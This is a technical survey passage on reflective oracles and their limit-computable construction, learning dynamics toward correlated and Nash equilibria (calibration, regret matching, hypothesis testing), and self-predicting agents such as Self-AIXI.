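The fixed-point proof that reflective oracles exist does not show how to build one. No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can produce an endless sequence of finite tables that converges to one.

### Why no program can replace the oracle

Suppose a program could calculate how likely some reflective oracle is to answer yes to any query, with an error of less than 1/3. We could then write a program T that obtains its own source code and calculates how likely the oracle is to answer yes to the question "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?" T outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

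T involves no chance, so its output is certain. If T outputs 1, the oracle must always answer yes, so the calculation gives more than 2/3, which makes T output 0. If T outputs 0, the oracle must always answer no, and the calculation makes T output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program we started with cannot exist.

A program that reverses the oracle's answer about itself avoids this contradiction because it receives a random answer, not the probability behind it. Asking many times does not bring the contradiction back. If a program does the opposite of the majority of 1,001 answers, the oracle can still answer yes half the time, since the majority is then also a fair coin toss.

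### Tables that converge to an oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their construction starts with a list of all possible queries. A table of size *k* gives a probability of yes for each of the first *k* queries, and each entry is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The number of possible tables is finite for each *k* but grows very quickly as *k* increases.

| *k* | Spacing | Possible values per entry | Possible tables |
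|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 33 | 33⁵ = 39,135,393 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1,025 | about 1.3 · 10³⁰ |

A finite calculation can check whether a table contradicts itself.

1. Run the program in each of the *k* queries for at most *k* steps, on every possible sequence of coin flips.
2. If the program asks one of the first *k* queries, look up the table's entry *a*. Continue with a yes with probability *a* − 1/2ᵏ and with a no with probability 1 − *a* − 1/2ᵏ, counting negative values as zero. Abandon the run in the remaining cases, and whenever the program asks a later query.
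3. Add up the probabilities of the runs that output 1, and do the same for 0.
4. Reject the table if the total for 1 is above the query's threshold *p* but the entry is not 1, or if the total for 0 is above 1 − *p* but the entry is not 0.

The margin of 1/2ᵏ allows for rounding. If a table is a rounded copy of a real reflective oracle, the totals never exceed the true probabilities, so the table always passes. Leike and colleagues used a margin half as large, which is too small for one step of their proof. Wyeth and colleagues use 1/2ᵏ.

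One example is a program that asks the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2, outputs the opposite of the answer, and finishes within five steps. At *k* = 5, if the table's entry for this query is 14/32, the total for output 1 is 1 − 14/32 − 1/32 = 17/32. That is above the threshold, so the entry should have been 1 and the table fails. Only entries of 15/32, 16/32 and 17/32 pass. As *k* grows, the permitted range narrows towards 1/2, the value that every reflective oracle must have for this query.

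The search then builds larger tables from smaller ones. A table of size *k* + 1 extends one of size *k* if their shared entries differ by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. The search picks an extension that passes the check, then an extension of that, and so on. If no extension passes, it goes back to the previous table and tries another extension of it.

Some path through these tables never ends, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded copies pass at every size. The search also cannot keep changing its mind about small tables. There are finitely many of each size, and it never returns to one after exhausting all its extensions. So it eventually settles on a table of size 1, then on one of size 2, and so on. From then on, the entries in the table of size *k* can move by at most

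1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + … = 1/2ᵏ.

The limit is a reflective oracle. If a program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the total for 1 eventually rises above *p*, and every later table must have a 1 in that entry.

Nobody can tell in general when the search has settled. Suppose query 20 is whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the program does output 1, but only after a billion steps. If the search enters a 0 for this query, the mistake can't be detected until the tables have a billion entries. By then the entry cannot drift from 0 to 1, so the search has to go back to size 20, which it can do only after ruling out every table that extends the mistaken one. No method can predict what every program will do, though a person might easily predict what this one will do.

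Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to any finite number of output symbols. Their check also requires that the answers never switch from no back to yes as the threshold rises, and that the cutoffs for the different symbols can sum to 1. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the equilibrium strategies for players who know each other's programs.

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

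Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle does not in general reveal which programs halt, even though it answers questions about the output of arbitrary programs. Suppose that some program H, given any reflective oracle, could output 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and 0 with probability above 1/2 for those that do not. Let the oracle be the limit-computable one.

1. Ask the oracle whether H outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The answer is now certain in every case, which gives a completely reliable halting test.
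2. Use this test to calculate the oracle's own answers. For any query, the search produces estimates that converge. Write a program that looks for an estimate after stage *k* that differs from the one at stage *k* by more than 1/4, and halts if it finds one. Increase *k* until the test shows that this program never halts. The estimate at stage *k* is then within 1/4 of the true value.
3. The program T can now calculate the oracle's answer about T and do the opposite, which is the contradiction from before.

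This argument applies to every limit-computable reflective oracle. Other reflective oracles can decide halting, because any probability distribution is computable with a suitable oracle, including a distribution that produces a complete list of which programs halt.

The consistent guessing problem is to assign 0 or 1 to every program. The guess must match the program's output if that output is 0 or 1, but can be either value if the program runs forever. Anyone who could compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities could solve this problem by asking the oracle whether each program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then rounding the oracle's probability of answering yes to 0 or 1. No program can solve the problem, but it is easier than deciding whether programs halt, as the title of *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* states.

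### Between the computable and the limit-computable

With a limit-computable oracle, the class of strategies contains every computable strategy, and every strategy in it is limit-computable. Both inclusions are strict. The prior ζ belongs to the class but is not computable, because no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The class does not contain every limit-computable strategy, because ζ dominates the whole class and no limit-computable predictor can match all the others.

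Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, and it is not clear what the classes of distributions computable with different oracles have in common. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if a program can calculate a distribution's probabilities to any chosen precision, then that distribution is computable with every reflective oracle. They leave open whether this is true of any other distribution.

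### Matching pennies without coin flips

*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) demonstrates a problem that arises when programs cannot randomise during play. Two players repeat matching pennies forever. Each may choose a program at random before the first round, using any probabilities, but the program then calculates every move from the record of wins and losses. A player's payoff is essentially the long-run share of rounds he wins.

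If the programs must always produce a move, this game has no Nash equilibrium. There are only countably many programs, so however player 2 chooses hers, some finite list contains it with probability at least 99 per cent. Suppose the list has 1,000 programs. Player 1 can write the list into his own program, play as though she were using the first entry, and move to the next entry whenever he loses. If her program is on the list, he loses at most 1,000 rounds and wins all the others, so his expected share is at least 0.99. Player 2 can exploit any choice of his in the same way. In an equilibrium each player would need a share of at least 0.99, but the shares add up to 1.

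More computing power does not help. Brand and Dowe point out that the argument still holds if both players' programs can use the same conventional oracle, such as a halting oracle. The argument does not apply to the class built from a reflective oracle, because strategies in that class can randomise in every round.

The outcome changes if programs may run forever and a missing answer counts as tails. Player 1, who wants to match, now has a strategy that loses only finitely many rounds against any program. He numbers all programs, counts his losses so far, and runs the program with that number. If that program never answers, his own program doesn't either, and both count as tails. Player 2 cannot reverse this method, because she would have to show heads exactly when the other program runs forever. The rule for missing answers therefore gives Player 1 the advantage in a game that otherwise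 looks symmetric. Completion by a reflective oracle avoids this imbalance, because for every strategy in the resulting class, the class also contains the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

### What would a usable version need?

A practical version would have to produce its answers within a time limit. Without randomisation, a contest between a predictor and an evader trying not to be predicted would then depend on which has more computing power. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard notes that for any time limit, some predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate within that limit, and some evader escapes every predictor that runs within it. He calls the result an arms race in computational resources.

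Randomisation removes the need to outcompute the opponent, but finding the right probabilities can be hard even in a single round. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives little help in finding it. One such problem involves a huge network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. Given a junction with a street out but none in, the task is to find another junction where a path begins or ends. Following the streets from the first junction eventually leads to one, because the path cannot loop and the network is finite. But the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

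This difficulty also applies to reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who use one to choose their best action in a one-shot game play a Nash equilibrium. A fast general method for finding consistent answers to the players' queries would therefore find equilibria quickly, and so solve every problem in PPAD quickly. The difficulty arises in games with many actions, while in matching pennies the answers are easy to find.

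The post *Resource limited reflective oracles* proposes oracles that are computable because they only have to be right about programs that finish in time. The idea fails in a simple version where the oracle must be right about every program whose running time is polynomial in its input *n*. A program could run a slow calculation for *n* steps and, if it has not finished, ask the oracle what the same program would output for the input 2ⁿ. Starting from 4, the next inputs would be 16, 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Each run stays within its time limit, but together the runs can complete any calculation that ever ends.

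The post therefore sets a single limit on the running time and query length of every program in such a chain. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any answer. Only finitely many queries then matter, so a program can find suitable answers.

Such an oracle would still be very powerful. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and we want to know whether any setting opens it. We write a program that sets the switches at random and outputs 1 if the lock opens. The probability of a 1 is zero if no setting works, and at least 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, if one does. A single query with a threshold of 1/2²¹ distinguishes the two cases. The post uses this method to show that if an ordinary program can check proposed solutions to a problem within some time limit, a program with the oracle can solve the problem in time proportional to that limit. It also argues that programs with the oracle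 can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve with a correspondingly limited amount of memory.

These results mean that computing the oracle's answers must be at least as hard as solving all those problems. The underlying proofs also need work. A commenter wrote that the proof that such oracles exist did not seem rigorous, though he expected it to work, and that the proof of the memory result was unclear. The existence proof by Fallenstein and colleagues for finite lists of queries would probably fill the first gap.

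*Bounded oracle induction* uses a time-limited oracle of this kind to build a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The post states that the oracle's time limit needs to grow only polynomially with the quantities that set the size of the task, such as the time allowed to the competing programs, but it leaves the proof to a sequel.

Much of the computational difficulty comes from the exact thresholds, which a player rarely needs. An oracle that only had to be right when a probability differed from the threshold by more than 0.01 could no longer detect a single working setting among a million. If a program makes no queries, about 26,500 trial runs are enough to estimate its output probability to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. If programs query the oracle about each other, computing its answers would still require finding an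 equilibrium.

### Errors and disagreements

A player who stops the search for a limit-computable oracle early does not know how wrong the current table is. This need not matter for a finite group of programs that always halt and query only each other, because any consistent set of answers about them extends to a full oracle and never needs revision. But a player with a universal prior considers all programs, including those that may never halt. Small errors in such a prior can also be harmful if the opponent's strategy has a low prior weight, as Li and Teng showed.

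In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, Wyeth (2026) proves that some mixture of all computable probability distributions is limit-computable without any oracle, and this mixture can be used as a prior. Wyeth's method, which he worked out with Ebtekar and Hutter, assigns a computable distribution to every program, so it need not identify the programs that already compute one.

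1. Treat the program's outputs as ranges within which the probabilities of various histories must lie.
2. Run the program for longer and longer, adding ranges as they appear, and stop for good if they conflict.
3. At each stage, use a fixed rule to choose a distribution that fits all the ranges so far.

If the program computes a proper distribution, the ranges shrink to it. Otherwise, the program gives only finitely many usable ranges, and the method converges to some other computable distribution. Mixing the results with weights that add up to 1 gives the prior. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of this kind was not limit-computable. Wyeth expects the method to work for their weights too, but leaves the details to the reader.

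A player with this prior learns to predict every computable opponent. But like any mixture of all computable distributions, the prior lies outside the class it covers, so it does not solve the grain of truth problem. The result also gives no bound on the error at any stage.

Even with good approximations, the players would have to agree on the same oracle. In the coordination game where matching on heads gives a payoff of 1 and matching on tails gives 1/2, suppose the players' two comparison queries come first on the list. A search that tries low entries first settles on "always no", so both players show tails. A search that tries high entries first settles on "always yes", so both show heads. The search order therefore determines the equilibrium, and players who search in different orders can end up with different oracles and fail to coordinate.

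Even if the players use the same order, they would also have to agree on when to stop, because a player with a faster computer may have abandoned a table that the other still uses. They could write down and share a finite table, unlike a full reflective oracle, but somebody would first have to choose it.

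## Can players reach equilibrium without priors about each other?

The player who mistook a repeating pattern of heads, heads, tails for a fair coin could have found his error by counting, since heads came up in two of every three rounds. Some learning methods rely only on such counts. They need neither a prior over strategies nor an oracle, though most of them lead to an equilibrium weaker than Nash equilibrium.

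### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if the frequencies match his forecasts, so that heads comes up in about 30 per cent of the rounds in which he gives it a probability of 0.3, and so on. Let N(*p*) be the number of rounds up to round *t* in which he forecast heads with probability *p*, and let ρ(*p*) be the share of those rounds in which heads came up. Calibration requires

Σ |ρ(*p*) − *p*| · N(*p*)/*t* → 0,

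where the sum covers all the forecasts he has used. Player 1's constant forecast of 1/2 fails, because the sum stays near 1/6. A constant forecast of 2/3 would pass, even though it misses the pattern completely. Calibration is thus a much weaker property than the merging of forecasts in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

Foster and Vohra (1997) show in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that if two players make calibrated forecasts of each other and best-respond to them one round at a time, the frequencies of their joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria of the single-round game. A correlated equilibrium is like having an umpire who draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, where neither player can expect to gain by doing something else if the other follows the umpire.

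Correlation can make both players better off. In a game of Shapley's, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 wins if the numbers match, and player 2 wins if hers is one higher than his (1 counts as one higher than 3). Otherwise nobody wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, both pick uniformly at random and each wins a third of the time. Suppose instead that the umpire draws one of the six winning combinations uniformly at random and tells each player only their own number. If player 1 is told to pick 1, player 2 is equally likely to have been told 1 or 2, so he wins half the time by obeying and can't do better by switching. The same is true for player 2, so each wins half the rounds.

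The proof that calibration leads to correlated equilibria is short. In every round where player 1 chose some action *x*, it was a best response to his forecast, so *x* is also a best response to the average of his forecasts over those rounds. Because he is calibrated, that average is close to the frequencies with which player 2 chose each action in those rounds. If player 1 knew only that he was about to choose *x*, he would therefore have no reason to choose anything else, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

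The players have to break ties in a fixed way. Foster and Vohra describe a game of matching pennies in which both players always forecast 1/2 and show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both are calibrated and both best-respond, but player 1 wins every round. Calibration also doesn't narrow down which correlated equilibrium the players reach, since in almost every game each one is the limit of play under some pair of calibrated rules.

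A forecaster must randomise to stay calibrated against every opponent. If player 2 can compute his forecast in advance, she can show the side he considers less likely, as in the diagonal argument against computable predictors. Heads then comes up after every low forecast and no high one, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2. Foster and Vohra credit Oakes with the general result for deterministic forecasts. The forecaster can avoid this by drawing his forecast at random just before each round, for example from two neighbouring values such as 0.5 and 0.6. Even if she knows the odds of the draw, she can't make heads come up only after the lower forecast. Foster and Vohra prove that some random rule of this kind is calibrated whatever she does.

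### Two kinds of regret

A player can also do without forecasts and calculate afterward how much more he would have earned by acting differently. His external regret is the extra reward per round he would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the moves the others actually made. His swap regret is the extra reward per round he would have earned against the same moves by following the best rule for replacing his actions, such as "play paper whenever I chose rock".

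Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same choice as each other and play each action equally often, where a win is worth 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. Neither has any external regret, because any single action would also have earned 1/2 on average. But each would have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so each has a swap regret of 1/2. With only two actions, such as heads and tails, a player with no external regret also has no swap regret, because always showing heads is the same as replacing tails with heads.

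The joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's swap regret tends to zero. If only external regret tends to zero, they approach a larger set, which Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls the coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would rather commit to a single action before hearing the umpire's recommendation, but a player might want to change his action after hearing it. The matching choices in rock-paper-scissors are an example.

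In matching pennies, if both players' external regret vanishes, their frequencies of heads converge to 1/2. Whatever player 2 did, player 1 would have won at least half the rounds by always showing one side of the coin, so with a regret of at most *r* he wins at least 1/2 − *r*. The same is true of player 2, so neither can win more than 1/2 + *r*. If she had shown heads in 60 per cent of rounds, player 1, who wins when the coins match, could have won 60 per cent by always showing heads. His regret would then be at least 0.1 − *r*, so this cannot happen when *r* is below 0.05.

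Foster and Vohra's forecaster also avoids swap regret, with forecasts in place of actions and squared error as the loss. If heads came up in half of the rounds in which it forecast 0.3, its regret would be the amount by which forecasting 0.5 in those rounds would have reduced its squared error. With *k* forecasts to choose from, its total expected regret for replacing any one with any other is at most √(2*k*T) after T rounds. For the eleven forecasts 0, 0.1, …, 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.047 per round.

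### Regret matching

The best-known procedure of this kind is in Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Each player needs to know his own payoffs and see everyone's past actions.

1. Choose any action in the first round.
2. After each round, let *j* be the action just chosen. For every other action *k*, add up how much more *k* would have earned in all the rounds in which the player chose *j*, and divide by the total number of rounds. This is the regret for *k*; a negative result counts as zero.
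3. In the next round, switch to *k* with probability equal to its regret divided by a constant μ. Otherwise repeat *j*. The constant must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating.

In the earlier coordination game, both players earn 1 if they match on heads, 1/2 if they match on tails, and nothing if they mismatch. Suppose μ is 4 and the players start with a mismatch.

| Round | Choices | Player 1's regret | Player 2's regret | Chances of switching |
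|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads, tails | 0.5 | 1 | 1/8 and 1/4 |
| 2 | Heads, tails | 0.5 | 1 | 1/8 and 1/4 |
| 3 | Heads, heads | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Player 1's regret after round 3 is (0.5 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0, and from then on both players show heads forever. If he had switched in round 3 instead of player 2, both would have shown tails. Her regret would still have been (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5 because of the first two rounds, and her chance of switching would be 1/8, then 1/16, then 1/40, then zero. The players would therefore have a probability of about 80 per cent of staying with tails, the worse equilibrium.

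The chance of repeating an action is essential. If both players switched whenever they had any regret, and one started on heads and the other on tails, they would swap every round and never match.

When all players follow the procedure, the joint frequencies converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1, but they may keep moving near this set. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the frequencies either converge to a Nash equilibrium without randomisation or leave the set infinitely often.

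A simpler version shows why regret shrinks like one over the square root of time. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more he would have earned by always choosing it. He then picks among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to the totals. Suppose the totals in matching pennies are 6 for heads and 2 for tails, so player 1 shows heads with probability 3/4. If player 2 shows heads, the total for heads rises by 1/4 on average, and the total for tails falls by 3/4. Weighted by the totals themselves, the changes cancel:

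6 · 1/4 − 2 · 3/4 = 0.

They also cancel if she shows tails. So the expected sum of the squared positive totals grows each round by at most the squares of the changes, which add up to at most 1 with two actions. After *t* rounds the sum is at most *t* on average, so the expected totals are at most √*t* and the regret per round is at most 1/√*t*, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. No method can improve on this rate in general, because luck alone produces differences of about √*t* against an opponent who tosses coins.

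The simpler version removes external regret against any opponent. The three-step procedure gives no such protection to a player who uses it alone, since an adversary who knows the procedure can keep his regret positive. Another version protects him against swap regret, but he has to solve a system of equations in every round. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, the players see only their own past rewards, and they use the rounds in which they chose an action to estimate what it would have earned in other rounds. The limit points of play are still correlated equilibria.

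Older methods for reducing a player's swap regret need a number of rounds at least proportional to the player's number of actions, *n*. In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, published methods that bring swap regret below ε in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log *n*. The exponent is roughly 1/ε, and they proved that this steep dependence on ε is unavoidable unless the number of rounds again grows with *n* rather than log *n*. For ε = 0.1 and a million actions, the older methods still need fewer rounds if one ignores constants. The new methods need fewer when the number of actions is astronomically large, for example when each action is a complete plan for a long game.

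### Why Nash equilibrium is harder

These procedures are all uncoupled, meaning that none requires a player to know the others' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers deterministic rules under which each player's mixed strategy changes smoothly over time, based on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs. No such rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium.

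One proof uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone randomises evenly. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 must choose his first action with probability 0.52 in equilibrium to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two still randomise evenly. Player 1's rule must therefore keep him at 0.52 in the changed game when the others are at 1/2. Because his rule ignores player 3's payoffs, it must also keep him there in the original game when the others are at 1/2.

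Therefore, when any one of the three players alone drifts away from 1/2, he does not correct himself. If the rule pulled all nearby starting points toward the equilibrium at a steady rate, the volume of a small cloud of those points would shrink. The rate of shrinkage depends only on how strongly each player corrects his own deviations, which is zero here. So the equilibrium cannot be stable in the sense the theorem requires.

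Correlated equilibrium avoids the problem because its definition consists of separate linear conditions, each involving one player's payoffs. The players' shared history also serves as a signal that correlates their choices. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. By that standard, a shared reflective oracle counts as coordination in the learning process.

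Knowing everyone's payoffs does not always make convergence possible. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They require only that play change continuously and deterministically and stay put at any Nash equilibrium. They count a rule as convergent if some continuous score falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. In one game with two players and three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop, and no such rule converges.

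The obstacle is that the equilibria can form a loop with a hole in it. For example, suppose the equilibria are the rim of a disk, and every interior point moves straight up until it reaches the rim. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but a path that begins just above the bottom of the rim ends at the top. The score would have to fall along that path, yet be the same at the bottom and the top. This rule therefore fails, and the theorem shows that every other rule does too.

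Games with such loops are rare, but the problem is more common for approximate equilibria. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, extends the result to ε-Nash equilibria, for ε up to about 0.09 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Small changes to the payoffs do not remove this obstacle, so it affects a set of games of positive size. The extension assumes that the rule treats all approximate equilibria as final, which demands more than staying put at exact ones.

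If a game's equilibria are isolated points, one rule that converges is to pick an equilibrium, move straight towards it and slow down as the players' possible gains from deviating shrink. But this requires finding an equilibrium first, which is PPAD-hard, and Milionis and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has this difficulty.

### Random search

Both impossibility theorems concern deterministic rules. Players who experiment at random can find Nash equilibria without knowing one another's payoffs. Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003) describes a way to do this that resembles statistical testing. Young gives the two-player version.

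1. Pick at random a hypothesis about the probabilities with which the opponent chooses her actions.
2. Play a smoothed best response, which mostly takes the best action but gives the others some probability.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/*s*.
4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for *s* rounds. If their frequencies differ from the hypothesis by more than a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise keep the hypothesis.

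When both hypotheses are nearly right, each player responds well to the other, and the hypotheses pass many tests. Otherwise one of them soon fails a test, and the search resumes. For large *s* and small τ, play is an ε-Nash equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of rounds. If the players increase *s* and reduce τ slowly enough, the probability that play is close to equilibrium tends to 1. This is consistent with Foster and Young's earlier theorem on perturbed payoffs, because players who smooth their responses do not maximise exactly.

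Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who remember only the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium if the game has one without randomisation. A player repeats his action if no player changed action between those two rounds and his own action was a best response. Otherwise he chooses at random. Once the players have played such an equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there forever. For equilibria in general, Young reports from the same paper that no uncoupled rule that uses only a fixed number of past rounds converges with probability 1 in every game, even to an ε-Nash equilibrium. This result does not apply to hypothesis testing, because a player also remembers the hypothesis he drew.

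Searching at random is slow. Suppose 20 players have two actions each and the game has a single equilibrium without randomisation. Random choices hit it about once in a million rounds, and hitting it twice in a row takes on the order of a trillion. Milionis and colleagues note that the crudest method, jumping to random points until one happens to be a good approximation of an equilibrium, succeeds but takes exponential time. More recent work tries to direct the search. In Yang and Wu's *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (2025), players sometimes abandon a hypothesis even when it hasn't failed a test, and do so more often when they are earning little. Play converges to a selected subset of approximate Nash equilibria.

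Players can also reach Nash equilibrium by responding to a shared forecast. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, all players see a public forecast that satisfies a weaker form of calibration, which a deterministic algorithm can achieve. When they respond to it, the joint frequencies of their actions converge to averages of Nash equilibria. The forecast plays much the same role as the shared oracle does for Bayesian players, but an ordinary program can produce it.

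A player may not want to follow even a successful learning rule. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives this example, in which player 1 chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's best reply to top is to play right, so the only equilibrium is (top, right), which gives each player 13. But if player 1 always plays bottom, player 2 learns to play left, and he gets 15. Her learning rule is uncoupled, meaning it doesn't depend on his payoffs, so she cannot tell whether bottom is his best action. Schipper proves that no uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in all finite games is a best response to itself. This objection applies less to Kalai and Lehrer's players, because they already best-respond over the whole future and would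 teach an opponent this way if they expected to gain from it.

### What regret leaves out

Regret compares a player's actions with alternatives while holding the other players' moves fixed. Suppose player 2 uses a grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and player 1 always defects. Player 1 earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating would have earned him 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round against player 2's actual moves, so he has no regret. But if he had always cooperated, player 2 would have too, and he would have earned 3 per round.

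Regret matching even destroys existing cooperation. While both players cooperate, player 1 could have earned 4 instead of 3 in every round, so his regret for defection is 1. With μ = 10, he defects with probability 1/10 in each round and has about a 12 per cent chance of still cooperating after 20 such rounds. After his first defection, he never regrets defecting and never cooperates again. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the single-round game, so players without regret must end up defecting. Bayesian players with a grain of truth can cooperate forever because they consider how an opponent will react to their actions.

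Policy regret takes these reactions into account. It compares what a player earned with what he would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start, with the others responding to it. Against the grim trigger, permanent defection has a policy regret of about 2 per round.

No player can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose opponent A cooperates forever if player 1 cooperates in the first round, and defects forever otherwise. Opponent B does the reverse. Player 1 has to make his first move before he can learn which opponent he faces.

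| First move | Best average against A | Best average against B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 4 |
| Best fixed action | 3 | 4 |

If he cooperates in the first round with probability *p*, his expected policy regret is at least 3*p* against B and at least 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* against A. The larger of the two is always at least 1, however long the game lasts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari, who introduced policy regret in 2012, showed that it can tend to zero if the opponent reacts only to a fixed number of recent rounds. A player can then use each action for long blocks and see from most rounds in a block what he would have earned by always using that action. A Bayesian player has no better protection against A and B. He chooses the first move that looks better under his prior, and if he meets the opponent against whom that move is wrong, he never recovers the loss.

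### Large populations

Holding the opponents' moves fixed is harmless if a player never meets the same opponent twice. Suppose there is a large population for each role in a game, and in every round each player meets a random member of the other population. Each player then survives with probability γ; otherwise a newcomer with no experience takes his place. Nobody can later punish a player for what he does now, so grim triggers have no effect, and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma can only lower his payoff.

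In a steady state, the shares of players with each kind of experience stay the same. A fixed-point argument shows that a steady state exists for any learning rules. Each player then faces independent draws from an unchanging distribution, so he can learn to respond well by counting his opponents' past moves. With γ = 0.99, about 10 per cent of players have fewer than ten rounds of experience, and with γ = 0.999 only 1 per cent do. As γ approaches 1, nearly all players are experienced, and the average choices of the populations approach a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

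In matching pennies, no individual has to randomise for this to happen. If 60 per cent of the second population showed heads, nearly every experienced player in the first would notice and show heads, and the second population would then turn to tails. In a steady state the shares must therefore be close to one half. Players choose differently because some have happened to see more heads and others more tails. Although a steady state exists, the populations might not reach it. They might keep cycling, as two individual players do in Shapley's game if each best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves.

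## What if an agent must also predict itself?

In a large population, opponents rarely forecast any one player's moves. When the same two players meet in every round, each forecasts the other and acts on that forecast. Suppose player 1 wants to predict player 2's move ten rounds from now. Her move will be a best response to her forecast of him, and that forecast will depend on what he does in the meantime, so he also has to predict his own moves.

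The Bayesian players in the earlier sections instead plan for the whole future and assume they will carry out the plan. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such agents "decoupled" because they treat their own strategies as separate from the world they predict.

### A forecast in place of a plan

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this planning with a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. The agent keeps two mixtures. One covers the environments it might be in, as in AIXI, and the other covers the strategies it might be following. It updates the first on what it observes and the second on what it does. In each round it takes the action with the highest value of

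Q(*a*) = E[(1 − γ)*r* + γV],

where *r* is the next reward and V is the value of behaving from then on as the second mixture predicts. The agent chooses only its current action and forecasts the rest.

The agent can come to plan further ahead than this suggests, because its choices feed back into its forecasts. At first it improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Once it has learned to predict these better choices, V already includes one step of planning, and the next choice adds another. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the agent eventually does as well as one that plans over an infinite horizon.

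One condition is that the agent's mixture over strategies covers the agent's own strategy. This is a grain of truth problem with a single agent. Catt and colleagues did not show that any class of strategies meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar result. The oracle's method of comparing actions works here too, so the agent's strategy belongs to the class that its mixture covers.

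The other main condition is harder to meet. The agent's gap is the difference between the highest value it could achieve, according to its beliefs about the environment, and the value it expects from its predicted behaviour. From some round on, the expected gap after any action must be at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the action the agent takes, for some positive α below 1/γ − 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected gap after any other action can be at most about 11 per cent larger.

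The limit on α ensures that the gap disappears. Once the agent predicts itself accurately, today's gap is at most γ times the largest gap it could face tomorrow, because it takes the action that looks best. Under the condition, today's gap is therefore at most γ(1 + α) times the gap it expects tomorrow. Over *n* rounds the factor becomes (γ(1 + α))ⁿ, which tends to zero because γ(1 + α) is below 1.

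*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example in which the condition fails. An agent on an island would like to reach a second island but would rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose each round on the first island gives a reward of 0.5 and each round on the second gives 1, while the round of the jump and every round after drowning give 0. If the agent expects to swim with probability *p*, jumping is worth 0.9*p*. For *p* = 0.5 this is 0.45, so the agent stays and never discovers that it would have swum. Its gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the water, which is 25 per cent larger. An agent that planned two steps ahead would jump, because it would see that it could choose to swim.

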